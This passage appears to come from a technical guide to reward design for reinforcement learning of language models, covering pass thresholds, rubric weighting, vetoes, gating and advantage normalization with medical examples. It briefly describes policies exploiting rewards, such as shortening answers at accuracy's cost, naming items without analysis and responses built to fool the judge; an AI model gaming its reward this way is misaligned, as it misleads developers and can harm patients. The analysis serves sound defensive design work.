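A pass rate can also hide changes in quality. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 4. About 16% pass. Training then moves every response to 1.5 times its original distance from the pass mark, so that a 3 becomes a 2.5 and a 5 becomes a 5.5. The pass rate is still 16%, because no response has crossed the mark, but the share below 2 has risen from 16% to 37%. Logging only passes and fails would miss how much worse the failures had become, but adding a second cut at 2 would reveal it.

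In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) proves a general version of this for judges that mark several criteria. If the underlying scores follow a normal distribution, an analyst can never detect such a stretch from pass/fail verdicts, even by looking at how the verdicts on different criteria vary together. Adding a third grade makes the stretch detectable, because a stretch that moves no scores across one cutoff must move some across the other. Cole constructed 14 stretches, one for each of seven criteria on a mathematics set and a science set. All 14 changed the three-grade results without changing the pass/fail results. With 1,024 responses, a statistical test detected a 1.5-fold stretch at least 96.5% of the time.

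Even with more grades, a judge's scores could not distinguish a more confident style from real improvement if both raised a response's score on every criterion in the same proportion. Cole constructed a pair of policies whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 points but whose grades had identical distributions. Several searches through ordinary training outputs found no exact case of this. The statistical model also fitted the mathematics and science responses only roughly, and it failed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, so the theory is less secure in medicine, where it might be most useful.

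Cole recommends at least three grades, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. But the experiments measured whether an analyst could detect a change, and did not compare policies trained on two grades with policies trained on three. Developers can detect changes just as well by storing the judge's full grades while training on pass/fail, which requires almost nothing extra if the judge already gives grades.

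### Setting a threshold from expert marks

A threshold should come from responses that experts have marked as acceptable or not. The responses used to test the judge can serve, provided there are several for each question. Here is an invented result for 50 questions with eight responses each:

| Judge's grade | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 60 | 4 |
| 4 | 36 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 42 |
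| 2 | 6 | 84 |
| 1 | 3 | 140 |
| Total | 120 | 280 |

Next, the developers calculate the errors for every possible threshold:

| Pass threshold | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1% | 50% | 6% |
| 4 | 5% | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | 20% | 8% | 34% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% | 54% |

If the errors were random, the strength of the training signal would depend on 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.75 at a threshold of 4 and 0.73 at a threshold of 3. The thresholds differ more in the last column, where a third of the answers rewarded at 3 are wrong. It is safer to first set a limit on false passes, based on how much harm a wrong answer could do, and then use the lowest threshold that stays within it. A limit of 5% gives a threshold of 4.

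The mix of questions can change which threshold is better. If only 5% of the policy's answers were acceptable and the error rates stayed the same, 54% of passes would be wrong at a threshold of 4 and 35% at a threshold of 5. The stricter threshold might then be better despite its extra false fails.

The eight responses per question also show how many groups would tie at each threshold. If all responses in most groups fail at a threshold of 4, easier questions or larger groups are a better fix than lowering the threshold to 3, because they add signal without passing more wrong answers.

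Responses close to the threshold deserve extra attention. When Dash and colleagues selected examples for training a judge, they took several yes/no votes on each requirement. They labeled it as met if at least 75% of the votes were yes and as unmet if at most 37.5% were, and left out everything in between. Leaving responses out is harder when assigning rewards, but developers can have the judge regrade only the 3s and 4s several times and compare the average with the threshold. In the invented example, those grades cover 103 of the 400 responses, so this takes much less computation than regrading all of them.

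Developers who want to keep the grades need one more test, because acceptable/not acceptable marks can't show whether a 5 is better than a 4. Experts can compare pairs of answers to the same question, one graded 4 and the other 5, without seeing the grades. If they prefer the 5 in most pairs, the reward can preserve the difference, but if they choose it only about half the time, the two grades should earn the same reward. The same test on 1s and 2s shows whether partial credit would favor answers that are closer to correct. Bansal and colleagues ran a similar check before training, comparing their judge's scores with expert marks on about 100 rewritten queries to see whether it ranked the good ones above the weak ones.

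Choosing the threshold that performs best on one set of responses makes its error rates look lower than they are. A second set of marked responses gives a fairer estimate. It should come from different questions, because answers to the same question often share a mistake. For the same reason, 280 wrong answers to 50 questions provide less evidence than 280 wrong answers to 280 questions.

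## Scoring with a rubric: weights, vetoes and totals

A single grade suits a question with one answer. When a response has to meet several requirements, a rubric can list them as separate criteria. For example, if a family asks what to do about a man's chest pain, a good response has to tell them to call an ambulance and avoid dangerous advice, and it may also explain what could be wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric atomic if a judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and most rubrics for training are of this kind. Developers then have to combine the marks into one number, and how they do it can matter as much as the criteria.

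### Writing the criteria

Experts can write a rubric for each prompt. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench. Few developers can afford that for a training set, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They gave the models each question with a reference answer and asked for criteria that someone without specialist knowledge could check. The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average.

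Each criterion has one of four labels. A response that misses an "essential" criterion is invalid. "Important" criteria cover key reasoning, "optional" ones cover useful extras, and "pitfalls" describe common mistakes. In the medical set, 31% of the criteria are essential and 13% are pitfalls.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, one for using the formula and one for recommending about 150. Three important criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data. The rubric also has an optional criterion and a pitfall.

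Pitfalls are easy to score backwards. In the bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall is that the response "does not mention" the risks of overcorrection. Its weight is −1, so a response that leaves out the warning rightly loses a point. A pitfall in one of the science rubrics also has a weight of −1, but it says that the answer must not make a certain mistake, so a response that avoids the mistake loses a point if the rubric is applied literally. Developers who reuse such data should check that the wording of every pitfall matches the sign of its weight.

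Designers can also test a rubric on the reference answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several models draft a rubric for each question, then merged the drafts, keeping the criteria that most of them shared. Where a trustworthy reference answer existed, the model writing the rubric also had to confirm that the answer met every essential criterion, since any it failed would be wrong or unnecessary.

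### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of getting a total. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. For this formula to work, pitfall criteria have to describe the good behavior, so that a response gets the 0.9 for avoiding the mistake.

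In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels, decides how much each criterion counts, and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. With 16 responses per question and an average of 7.5 criteria, implicit aggregation takes 16 judgments per question and explicit aggregation takes about 120, but explicit aggregation shows which criteria contributed to the reward.

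The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO for 300 steps, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In one baseline, the judge rated responses from 1 to 10 without any rubric. In another, it was also given the reference answer. A third used the same four general criteria for every question, including correctness and conciseness.

Implicit aggregation did best overall. It beat the rating without a rubric by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, but its lead over the rating with a reference answer was small. The general criteria did worse than the rubrics written for each question. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, which may favor policies trained with it, but this doesn't affect the multiple-choice result.

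A further experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which made it possible to compare the physicians' own rubrics with generated ones:

| Training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
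| Generated rubric, written with a reference | 35.9% |

A model given a good reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. Rubrics it wrote without the reference were hardly better than showing the judge a reference answer directly. Most of a generated rubric's value therefore seems to come from the expert knowledge used to write it.

The labels did not seem to help. In another set of runs, full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%, rubrics without labels 38.8%, and rubrics with only the essential criteria 34.9%. The 1.6-point gain from removing the labels is too small to show that they do harm. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because models are bad at guessing which mistakes a policy will make.

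### How a weighted sum forgives a dangerous omission

The bicarbonate rubric has a total weight of 5.3. A response that recommends the full 780 milliequivalents, five times the reference dose, gets no credit for the dose, the reason for a partial dose or the warning. But it can still get 1.0 for the formula, 1.4 for the calculation and the patient's data, and 0.3 for interpreting the test result, for a total of 2.7, or 51% of the maximum reward.

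In a smaller, invented example, a family writes that a 71-year-old man has had crushing chest pressure for half an hour. The rubric's essential criterion is that the response tells them to call an ambulance now. The two optional criteria are that it explains the likely causes and that it says what to tell the ambulance crew. The negative criterion is that it suggests he drive himself to the hospital.

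Response P only tells the family to call an ambulance. Q covers both optional points but never mentions an ambulance. R covers everything but adds that he could drive himself if the ambulance is slow. S is harmless but unhelpful. The table shows their rewards when every criterion counts equally, with Gunjal and colleagues' weights, and with a cap or a veto applied to the weighted total. If a response misses the essential criterion or gives the harmful advice, the cap limits its reward to 0.3 and the veto sets it to 0.

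| Response | Ambulance | Optional points | Harmful advice | Equal weights | Label weights | Cap at 0.3 | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | yes | 0 | no | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Q | no | 2 | no | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| R | yes | 2 | yes | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0 |
| S | no | 0 | no | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0 |

With equal weights, Q and R both beat P. With the label weights, P comes out ahead, but only because the rubric is short. If it had two more optional criteria and Q met both, Q would score 0.68 and P 0.61. Giving the ambulance a larger weight only means that a response must make more minor points to compensate for leaving it out.

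Another problem arises when no response in the rollout group mentions an ambulance. Suppose two responses are like Q and four are like S. With the label weights, GRPO gives each Q an advantage of +1.41 and each S an advantage of −0.71, so the policy learns to add explanations to an answer that could lead to the man's death. Under the cap or the veto, all six rewards are equal, which avoids training the policy in the wrong direction but doesn't teach it to mention the ambulance.

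*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how much real rubrics penalize such omissions, using edited versions of a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the weighted sum by 0.9 points out of 100, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.

The same paper then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the same criteria combined in different ways. In the results below, "coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. "Appropriateness" is the score on a separate set of physician criteria that the model never trained on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

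| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups of criteria, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing the weights didn't help, but both ways of judging criteria together did. The last row is the paper's own method, ProRubric. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, and a group counts only if the response meets all the criteria in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

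Even with the best of these rewards, appropriateness ended far below its starting level, partly because longer responses still earned more reward. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Combining criteria differently helps most clearly in medicine and general dialogue.

### How much a veto should cancel

The broadest vetoes cancel the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by the marks on a set of "resist" criteria, so one violation makes the product zero. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rubric. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, breaking a "non-negotiable" criterion gives a penalty score to only one dimension of the rubric and leaves the other dimensions'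 scores unchanged.

A broad veto makes the judge's errors more damaging. If a judge recognizes 87.3% of met requirements, as Dash and colleagues' smaller judge did, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all three essential criteria will still fail the veto about a third of the time (1 − 0.873³). In a weighted sum, the same error removes only that criterion's share of the score.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested a softer rule. A language model first marks which criteria depend on others. Credit for using evidence well, for example, should depend on the facts being right. If p is the judge's score for the dependent criterion and q is the probability that its prerequisite holds, the credit is

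p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

where λ is the share of the credit that remains when the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the criterion doesn't apply at all without the other. If the ambulance were a strong prerequisite for the two optional points and the judge put its probability at 10%, those points would keep 28% of their value.

They compared this with a weighted sum and with a hard gate that removes all the dependent credit. These are the scores for a 7-billion-parameter policy:

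| Reward | Medical conversations | Legal cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 68.4 |
| Hard gate | 54.6 | 65.0 |
| Soft rule | 62.9 | 75.2 |

The hard gate did worse than no gate. On human-labeled cases, it kept 23% of the credit that responses deserved, compared with 65% for the soft rule. The training judge had just 8 billion parameters, and the average medical rubric had 11 dependencies, so there were many chances for one wrong mark to cancel others. Excluding ties, people preferred the soft rule's responses to the weighted sum's in 73% of comparisons.

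The soft rule doesn't help when no response in the group mentions an ambulance. Q still scores higher than S, so GRPO gives Q the same +1.41. A veto or a low cap is safer for the few omissions that could kill a patient, provided the judge can reliably detect them. The other criteria can use the soft rule or a plain weight.

### Letting code check some of the criteria

Yu and colleagues made their veto more dependable by having code, rather than the judge, check some of the criteria. Their policy answers questions about images, and many criteria concern a number, a date or a label. For these, a language model copies the value from the response without seeing the correct value, and code compares the two. The judge scores the remaining criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. It sees the text but not the image, so that it can't work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

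The reward is a weighted sum of the criterion scores, but it becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. A response that only partly meets one essential criterion can therefore still earn a reward.

Before applying the veto, the code stretches the scores on each criterion to separate responses that are close together. If all the scores in a group are high, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest 1. This can make the veto harsher than it looks. If a response scores 0.91 on two essential criteria but is the weakest in its group on both, each score becomes 0.5 and the response gets a reward of zero.

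Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions, once with their own reward and once with a reward that only checks the final answer. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks. Training with the answer-only reward raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on the three sets, and training with their reward raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. Because the two rewards differ in more than the veto, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the veto.

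In separate tests of the judge, adding the code reduced the share of criteria it wrongly credited. When responses discussed a problem but never gave a final answer, that share fell from 15.1% to 11.5%. On responses designed to fool the judge, it fell from 21.2% to 18.0%. Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed. In a medical rubric, code could check a drug dose or the number of days before a follow-up visit, but the judge would still need to check a diagnosis that has several names.

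### Variance-aware rewards for heart questions

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, used the heart questions from Gunjal and colleagues' medical set to train a 14-billion-parameter model. They wanted rewards that vary within a group and penalize negative criteria separately. Let s be the share of positive points a response earns and v the share of negative points it incurs. Their "hybrid" reward is

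R = max(0, 15s − 4.5v) + 5 if the response is perfect

Their "complexity" reward also takes account of n, the number of criteria in the rubric:

R = 20 × max(0, s − 0.5v)^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 × log(1 + n) / log 26)

Accuracy on 500 heart questions from HealthBench was 0.362 before training. It rose to 0.396 with explicit aggregation, 0.412 with implicit aggregation, 0.498 with the hybrid reward and 0.502 with the complexity reward. A 120-billion-parameter model scored 0.508, but it was also the judge in both training and testing.

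The gain is large, but Ahmadi and colleagues' explanation for it is doubtful. They argue that the last factor in the complexity reward makes the policy learn more from questions with long rubrics. But n is the same for every response to a question, so the factor cancels out of GRPO's advantages. Partial credit can't explain the difference from explicit aggregation either, because a weighted sum already gives partial credit.

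The remaining differences are the treatment of negative criteria, the bonus for a perfect response, and the use of each criterion's own points instead of four fixed weights. The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage, because it would have rewarded omissions if it kept pitfalls worded as "does not mention" and gave them a weight of +0.9.

A clinician reviewed 56 answers from the model trained with the complexity reward. She found 61% clinically acceptable, but 14% could have caused serious or life-threatening harm if someone had acted on them without further advice. Five answers missed a needed emergency referral. Neither reward has a veto, so a response that left out the referral could still earn most of the points.

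### Adding the criteria one at a time

A long rubric also makes it hard for the policy to learn which change raised its reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues start with a single criterion and add another every 50 to 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With four criteria, the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

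They also replaced marks with comparisons. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of responses in the group on each criterion, and a response's score is the share of the other responses it beats. With eight responses and 13 criteria, that takes 364 comparisons per question.

For medical conversations, they used the same 13 general criteria for every question. The trained 4-billion-parameter model improved on its starting score by these percentages:

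| Reward | All of HealthBench | Criteria that several physicians agreed on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional rubric reward | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Separate rubric for each question | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Curriculum without pairwise comparison | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Curriculum with pairwise comparison | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Nearly all of the medical gain came from the curriculum. In short fiction, where it is harder to score a story in isolation, the comparisons mattered more. The full method's stories beat the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.7% without the comparisons and 69.6% without the curriculum. Human readers preferred the full method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

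The weights depend only on the order in which the criteria are added. Once all 13 are in use, each of the first 12 has a weight of 1/24, even one about emergency care. A medical curriculum would therefore need a veto that applies from the first step onward.

### What the author of the rubric didn't think of

A rubric can reward only what its author thought to include, however the total is calculated. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, editing clinical answers to add a needless high-risk test barely changed the weighted reward, because no criterion forbade it. With ProRubric's failure clauses, which someone still had to think of, the same edit lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

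The objection applies to other rewards too. A reference answer contains only what its author wrote, and a judge that gives an overall grade uses criteria that nobody can inspect. An expert who reads a rubric can at least see its gaps, and they can be filled during training. *CARE* adds its resist criteria while the policy trains. *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model revise the rubric during training, but keeps a core of criteria that the language model may not change.

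General criteria may also catch what a rubric for one question misses. Motwani and colleagues' 13 general criteria did slightly better than separate rubrics for each question, whereas Gunjal and colleagues' four did worse. But Motwani and colleagues derived theirs from HealthBench's own rubrics, so they knew what would score well on the test, an advantage that developers of a real medical assistant don't have.

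Designers can look for gaps in the rubric before training by having clinicians rank several responses to the same question without seeing the rubric. Where the rubric ranks a response much higher than the clinicians do, the designers should ask what is wrong with the response. If the rubric doesn't cover that flaw, it is missing a criterion. If it does, the problem is in the judge's marks or in how the reward adds them up.

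## Combining the terms into one reward

Developers usually add other terms to a judge's verdict or a rubric total, to reward the right format, a reasonable length, responses in the user's language, or claims that match the evidence. How the terms are combined determines how far a gain on one can make up for a loss on another.

### Sums, products and conditions

Suppose there are two terms. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let e be 1 for a response within a length limit and 0 for a longer one. Three simple designs are:

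sum: R = c + 0.5 × e

product: R = c × e

condition: R = c × (1 + 0.5 × e)

| Response | Sum | Product | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right and short | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Right and long | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the policy gets 60% of long answers right and a smaller share of short ones. Under the sum, long answers earn 0.6 on average and short ones earn their accuracy plus 0.5, so short answers earn more if their accuracy is above 10%. Under the condition, short answers earn 1.5 times their accuracy, so they earn more only if it is above 40%. Under the product, long answers earn nothing, so short ones earn more at any accuracy above zero. The product gives wrong answers no reward, but it makes length as important as correctness.

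If only correct answers can earn the bonus for being short, developers can choose its weight, w, by deciding how much accuracy they would give up for shorter answers. Short answers earn more reward on average as long as the policy loses less than w/(1 + w) of its accuracy by giving them. The limit is a third of its accuracy at w = 0.5 and 9% at w = 0.1.

The format gate is also a condition, but it works in the opposite direction, withholding the correctness reward when the format fails. A condition on an extra such as length or style withholds that extra when the answer is wrong, so that good style can't make up for a wrong diagnosis. Its cost is that the policy learns nothing about length or style from questions it always gets wrong. Developers can use both:

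R = f × c × (1 + w × e)

*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) applies the second kind of condition to a model that recommends medical scans. One of its rewards measures how closely the model's reasoning resembles a reference, then multiplies the result by 1 if the recommendation is right and 0 if it is wrong. By contrast, *RARL* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about medical images, has a term that rewards longer outputs to encourage detailed explanations. If developers simply add such a term to the others, a model can raise its reward by explaining a wrong diagnosis at length.

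### A broken output that still earns a reward

A gate fails if any reward term bypasses it. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure in a system that trains a model to write its own software tools. For each task, the model writes a Python function and a schema, which is a short description of the function's name and inputs. A model that uses the tool sees only the schema, so the tool is useless if the schema names a function that isn't in the code.

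In an early version of the system, the reward was

R = format check + share of test questions answered + 0.5 × judge's score

A tool with a missing function got zero from both the format check and the tests, but the judge, which rated code quality, only halved its score for this fault. So a broken tool that the judge scored 0.4 before the penalty could still earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and its advantage would be positive whenever the group average was below 0.2.

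In a group of eight tools, the broken one gets an advantage of +2.65 if the other seven earn nothing, which is the highest possible in a group of that size. If the other seven work and each earn 2, its advantage is −2.65. So the leak does the most harm on the hardest tasks, where nearly every attempt fails.

Whether it harmed this run is less clear. Between the fifth and seventh updates, the share of tools that failed the format check rose from 2.6% to 28.6%, and the average reward fell from 2.12 to 1.40. Tam and colleagues blame the disagreement between the format check and the judge. But they write that training stopped failed attempts before the judge scored them. If so, a broken tool could not have earned the 0.2. Their other explanation avoids this problem. Code divided into several helper functions had earned high rewards, and the policy may have taken that style so far that it lost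 track of which function the schema named.

The arithmetic of the leak is sound either way, and so is the remedy, which is to apply the gate to the whole reward. With j as the judge's quality score, that means

R = f × (c + w × j)

and not f × c + w × j. Under the second formula, response E from the six-response example, with a good answer in a broken format, would lose its correctness reward but could still earn w for clear writing.

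The judge's term was still worth having. In the final system, removing it lowered accuracy on unfamiliar reasoning tasks from 78.3% to 67.8%.

### Why a weight doesn't fix a term's influence

For a weighted sum, GRPO's advantage is

A = [w₁ × (r₁ − mean of r₁) + w₂ × (r₂ − mean of r₂) + …] / standard deviation of the total

Each term's influence within a group therefore depends on its weight multiplied by how much the term varies there. Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-MED*, use such a sum to train models on medical questions in 13 languages:

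R = 0.65 × accuracy + 0.30 × language + 0.05 × format

GPT-4.1 scores accuracy from 0 to 1. It also gives a language score of 1 if the whole response is in the question's language and 0 otherwise. Code checks the format.

The table shows how much each term can add to a response's advantage in four invented groups. In each group, half the responses get the higher value on any term that varies, and the terms vary independently.

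| What varies in the group | Higher accuracy adds | Right language adds | Right format adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (0 or 1) and language | 1.82 | 0.84 | |
| Accuracy (0.6 or 0.7) and language | 0.42 | 1.95 | |
| Language only | | 2.00 | |
| Format only | | | 2.00 |

Only the first group reflects the intended priorities. In the second, language matters more than four times as much as accuracy, because the accuracy scores are close together. In the last group, a format term with a weight of 0.05 has as much effect as a correctness term could have on its own.

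### Normalizing each term first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out another problem with adding the terms first. Suppose there are two responses and two terms, each worth 0 or 1, so that a response's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the better response +0.71 and the worse one −0.71 no matter how far apart their totals are. (With the standard deviation used in the earlier examples, they would be +1 and −1.)

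Their alternative, GDPO, normalizes each term within the group, adds the results using the chosen weights, and rescales the sums over the whole batch of questions. Before that last step, the advantages are:

| Totals of the two responses | Terms added first (GRPO) | Terms normalized first (GDPO) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
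| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GDPO separates the middle case from the other two because the better response in that case scores higher on both terms. It still does not distinguish the first case from the last, which is reasonable because the responses in each differ on only one term.

With equal weights, GDPO can't distinguish between three responses that each satisfy exactly one of the two terms, although Liu and colleagues claim it can. Each response scores 1 on one term and 0 on the other, so the normalized values cancel exactly.

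GDPO brings a term's influence closer to its weight, because a term whose scores are close together no longer counts for less. But it can also magnify a judge's noise. Suppose that three of six answers are right, and that a judge also scores style, giving 0.81 to one of the wrong answers and 0.80 to all the others. If the terms have equal weight and are added before normalizing, the wrong answer with the 0.81 gets −0.99. If each term is normalized first, that answer gets −1 for correctness and +2.24 for style, a total of +1.24, while each right answer gets only +0.55. Rounding the style scores to the nearest tenth would prevent this 0.01 difference in style from outweighing correctness.

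### What GDPO's experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, where code could score every term, so their results don't show how well it works with a noisy judge.

In the tool-use task, the correctness term ranged from −3 to 3 and the format term from 0 to 1. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy and followed the required format in 76.3% of responses. GDPO raised these figures to 32.8% and 80.7%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and format compliance by 0.6.

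Liu and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the approach *Olmo 3* uses. Accuracy was 29.3%, but no response had the right format. They attribute this to unstable training. The scales of the terms may also have contributed, because without the division, a term with a range of 6 can easily outweigh one with a range of 1. Developers who drop the division should first put their terms on comparable scales.

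The mathematics task had one term for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length term was much easier to satisfy, and both methods brought it almost to its maximum within about 100 updates, while correctness at first declined. Because the terms were added together, the policy could gain reward by shortening its responses even if they became less accurate. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO. The share of its responses over the limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO.

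GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on all five mathematics tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on only three with a 7-billion-parameter model and two with a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Lowering the weight or adding a condition

Liu and colleagues first tried to protect the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by lowering the weight of the length term. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. They then kept the weight at 1 but gave the length reward only to correct answers.

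| Length reward | Method | AIME accuracy | Responses over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct short responses | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only for correct short responses | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition recovered accuracy with both methods, and with GDPO the model ended more accurate than it started. More responses also exceeded the length limit, because wrong answers no longer earned a reward for being short. On MATH, an easier set where the model gets about 94% of answers right, only 1.4% of GDPO's responses were too long.

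Adding the condition to GDPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 4.6 points, which is less than one and a half of the test's 30 problems. On the other four tests, it changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. There is stronger evidence that the condition makes weights more predictable. With the condition, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses, as one would expect.

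The same approach would suit a medical model that should give brief explanations. The condition can be a judge's grade, because the rule works with any threshold. For example, a response might earn the brevity reward only if the judge gives its diagnosis at least a 4.

Adding terms to the reward doesn't always reduce correctness. In the programming task, Liu and colleagues added a term for code that runs without errors. On one test set, this cut the share of faulty programs from 14.1% to 3.9% under GRPO, while the average share of tests passed rose from 63.2% to 65.6%.

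### CorrGRPO's correction

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the weighted sum alone and change only the number that GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms, so the term with the largest range can largely determine it. In one of their examples, three terms have a total variance of 15.55, and the third accounts for 91% of it. They replace each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which doesn't depend on scale:

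A = (R − group mean) / √(sum of all correlations between terms)

The sum includes each term's correlation with itself, which is 1 if the term varies within the group. If it doesn't vary, its entries are zero. In the example, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so every advantage in the group becomes 1.7 times as large.

All responses in a group share a divisor, so this correction can't change their order or the relative influence of the reward terms within the group. It changes how much each group counts relative to the others. If only one term varies, the divisor is 1. In the format-only group from the multilingual example, GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1, while CorrGRPO gives +0.025 and −0.025. A format term with a small weight therefore has little influence even when all the answers are wrong.

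Hu and colleagues tested the method on programming with a seven-term reward. A program earned 0.05 each for format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. It could also earn up to 0.30 for resembling the reference program and up to 0.20 for speed, but the speed reward required passing every test. A program that ran but failed a test could therefore still earn up to 0.70. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four test sets:

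| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

CorrGRPO did best at every size, while GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest. GDPO's advantage therefore seems to depend on the task and the set of terms. On tool use, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by about 2.7 points with each of two models. The main experiments don't compare CorrGRPO with only subtracting the mean, which would also keep small weights small. We therefore can't tell how much the correlations contribute.

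### Ranking only among answers with the same verdict

A judge's finer grades can also enter the reward without ever lifting a wrong answer above a right one. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, do this with a method called HERO, which combines a rule-based check of mathematics answers with a reward model's scores. The rule first divides the responses to a question into passes and fails. The training code then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each set, so that they run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. With s as the rescaled score,

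fail: R = −α + 2α × s

pass: R = (1 − β) + 2β × s

When α and β are both 0.1, failed responses get a reward between −0.1 and 0.1, and passing responses get one between 0.9 and 1.1. The two ranges can't overlap as long as α + β is below 1.

For example, each of the six responses to the clinical question passes if it follows the format and the judge gives it a grade of at least 4.

| Response | Format | Judge's grade | Passes? | Reward | Advantage |
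| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
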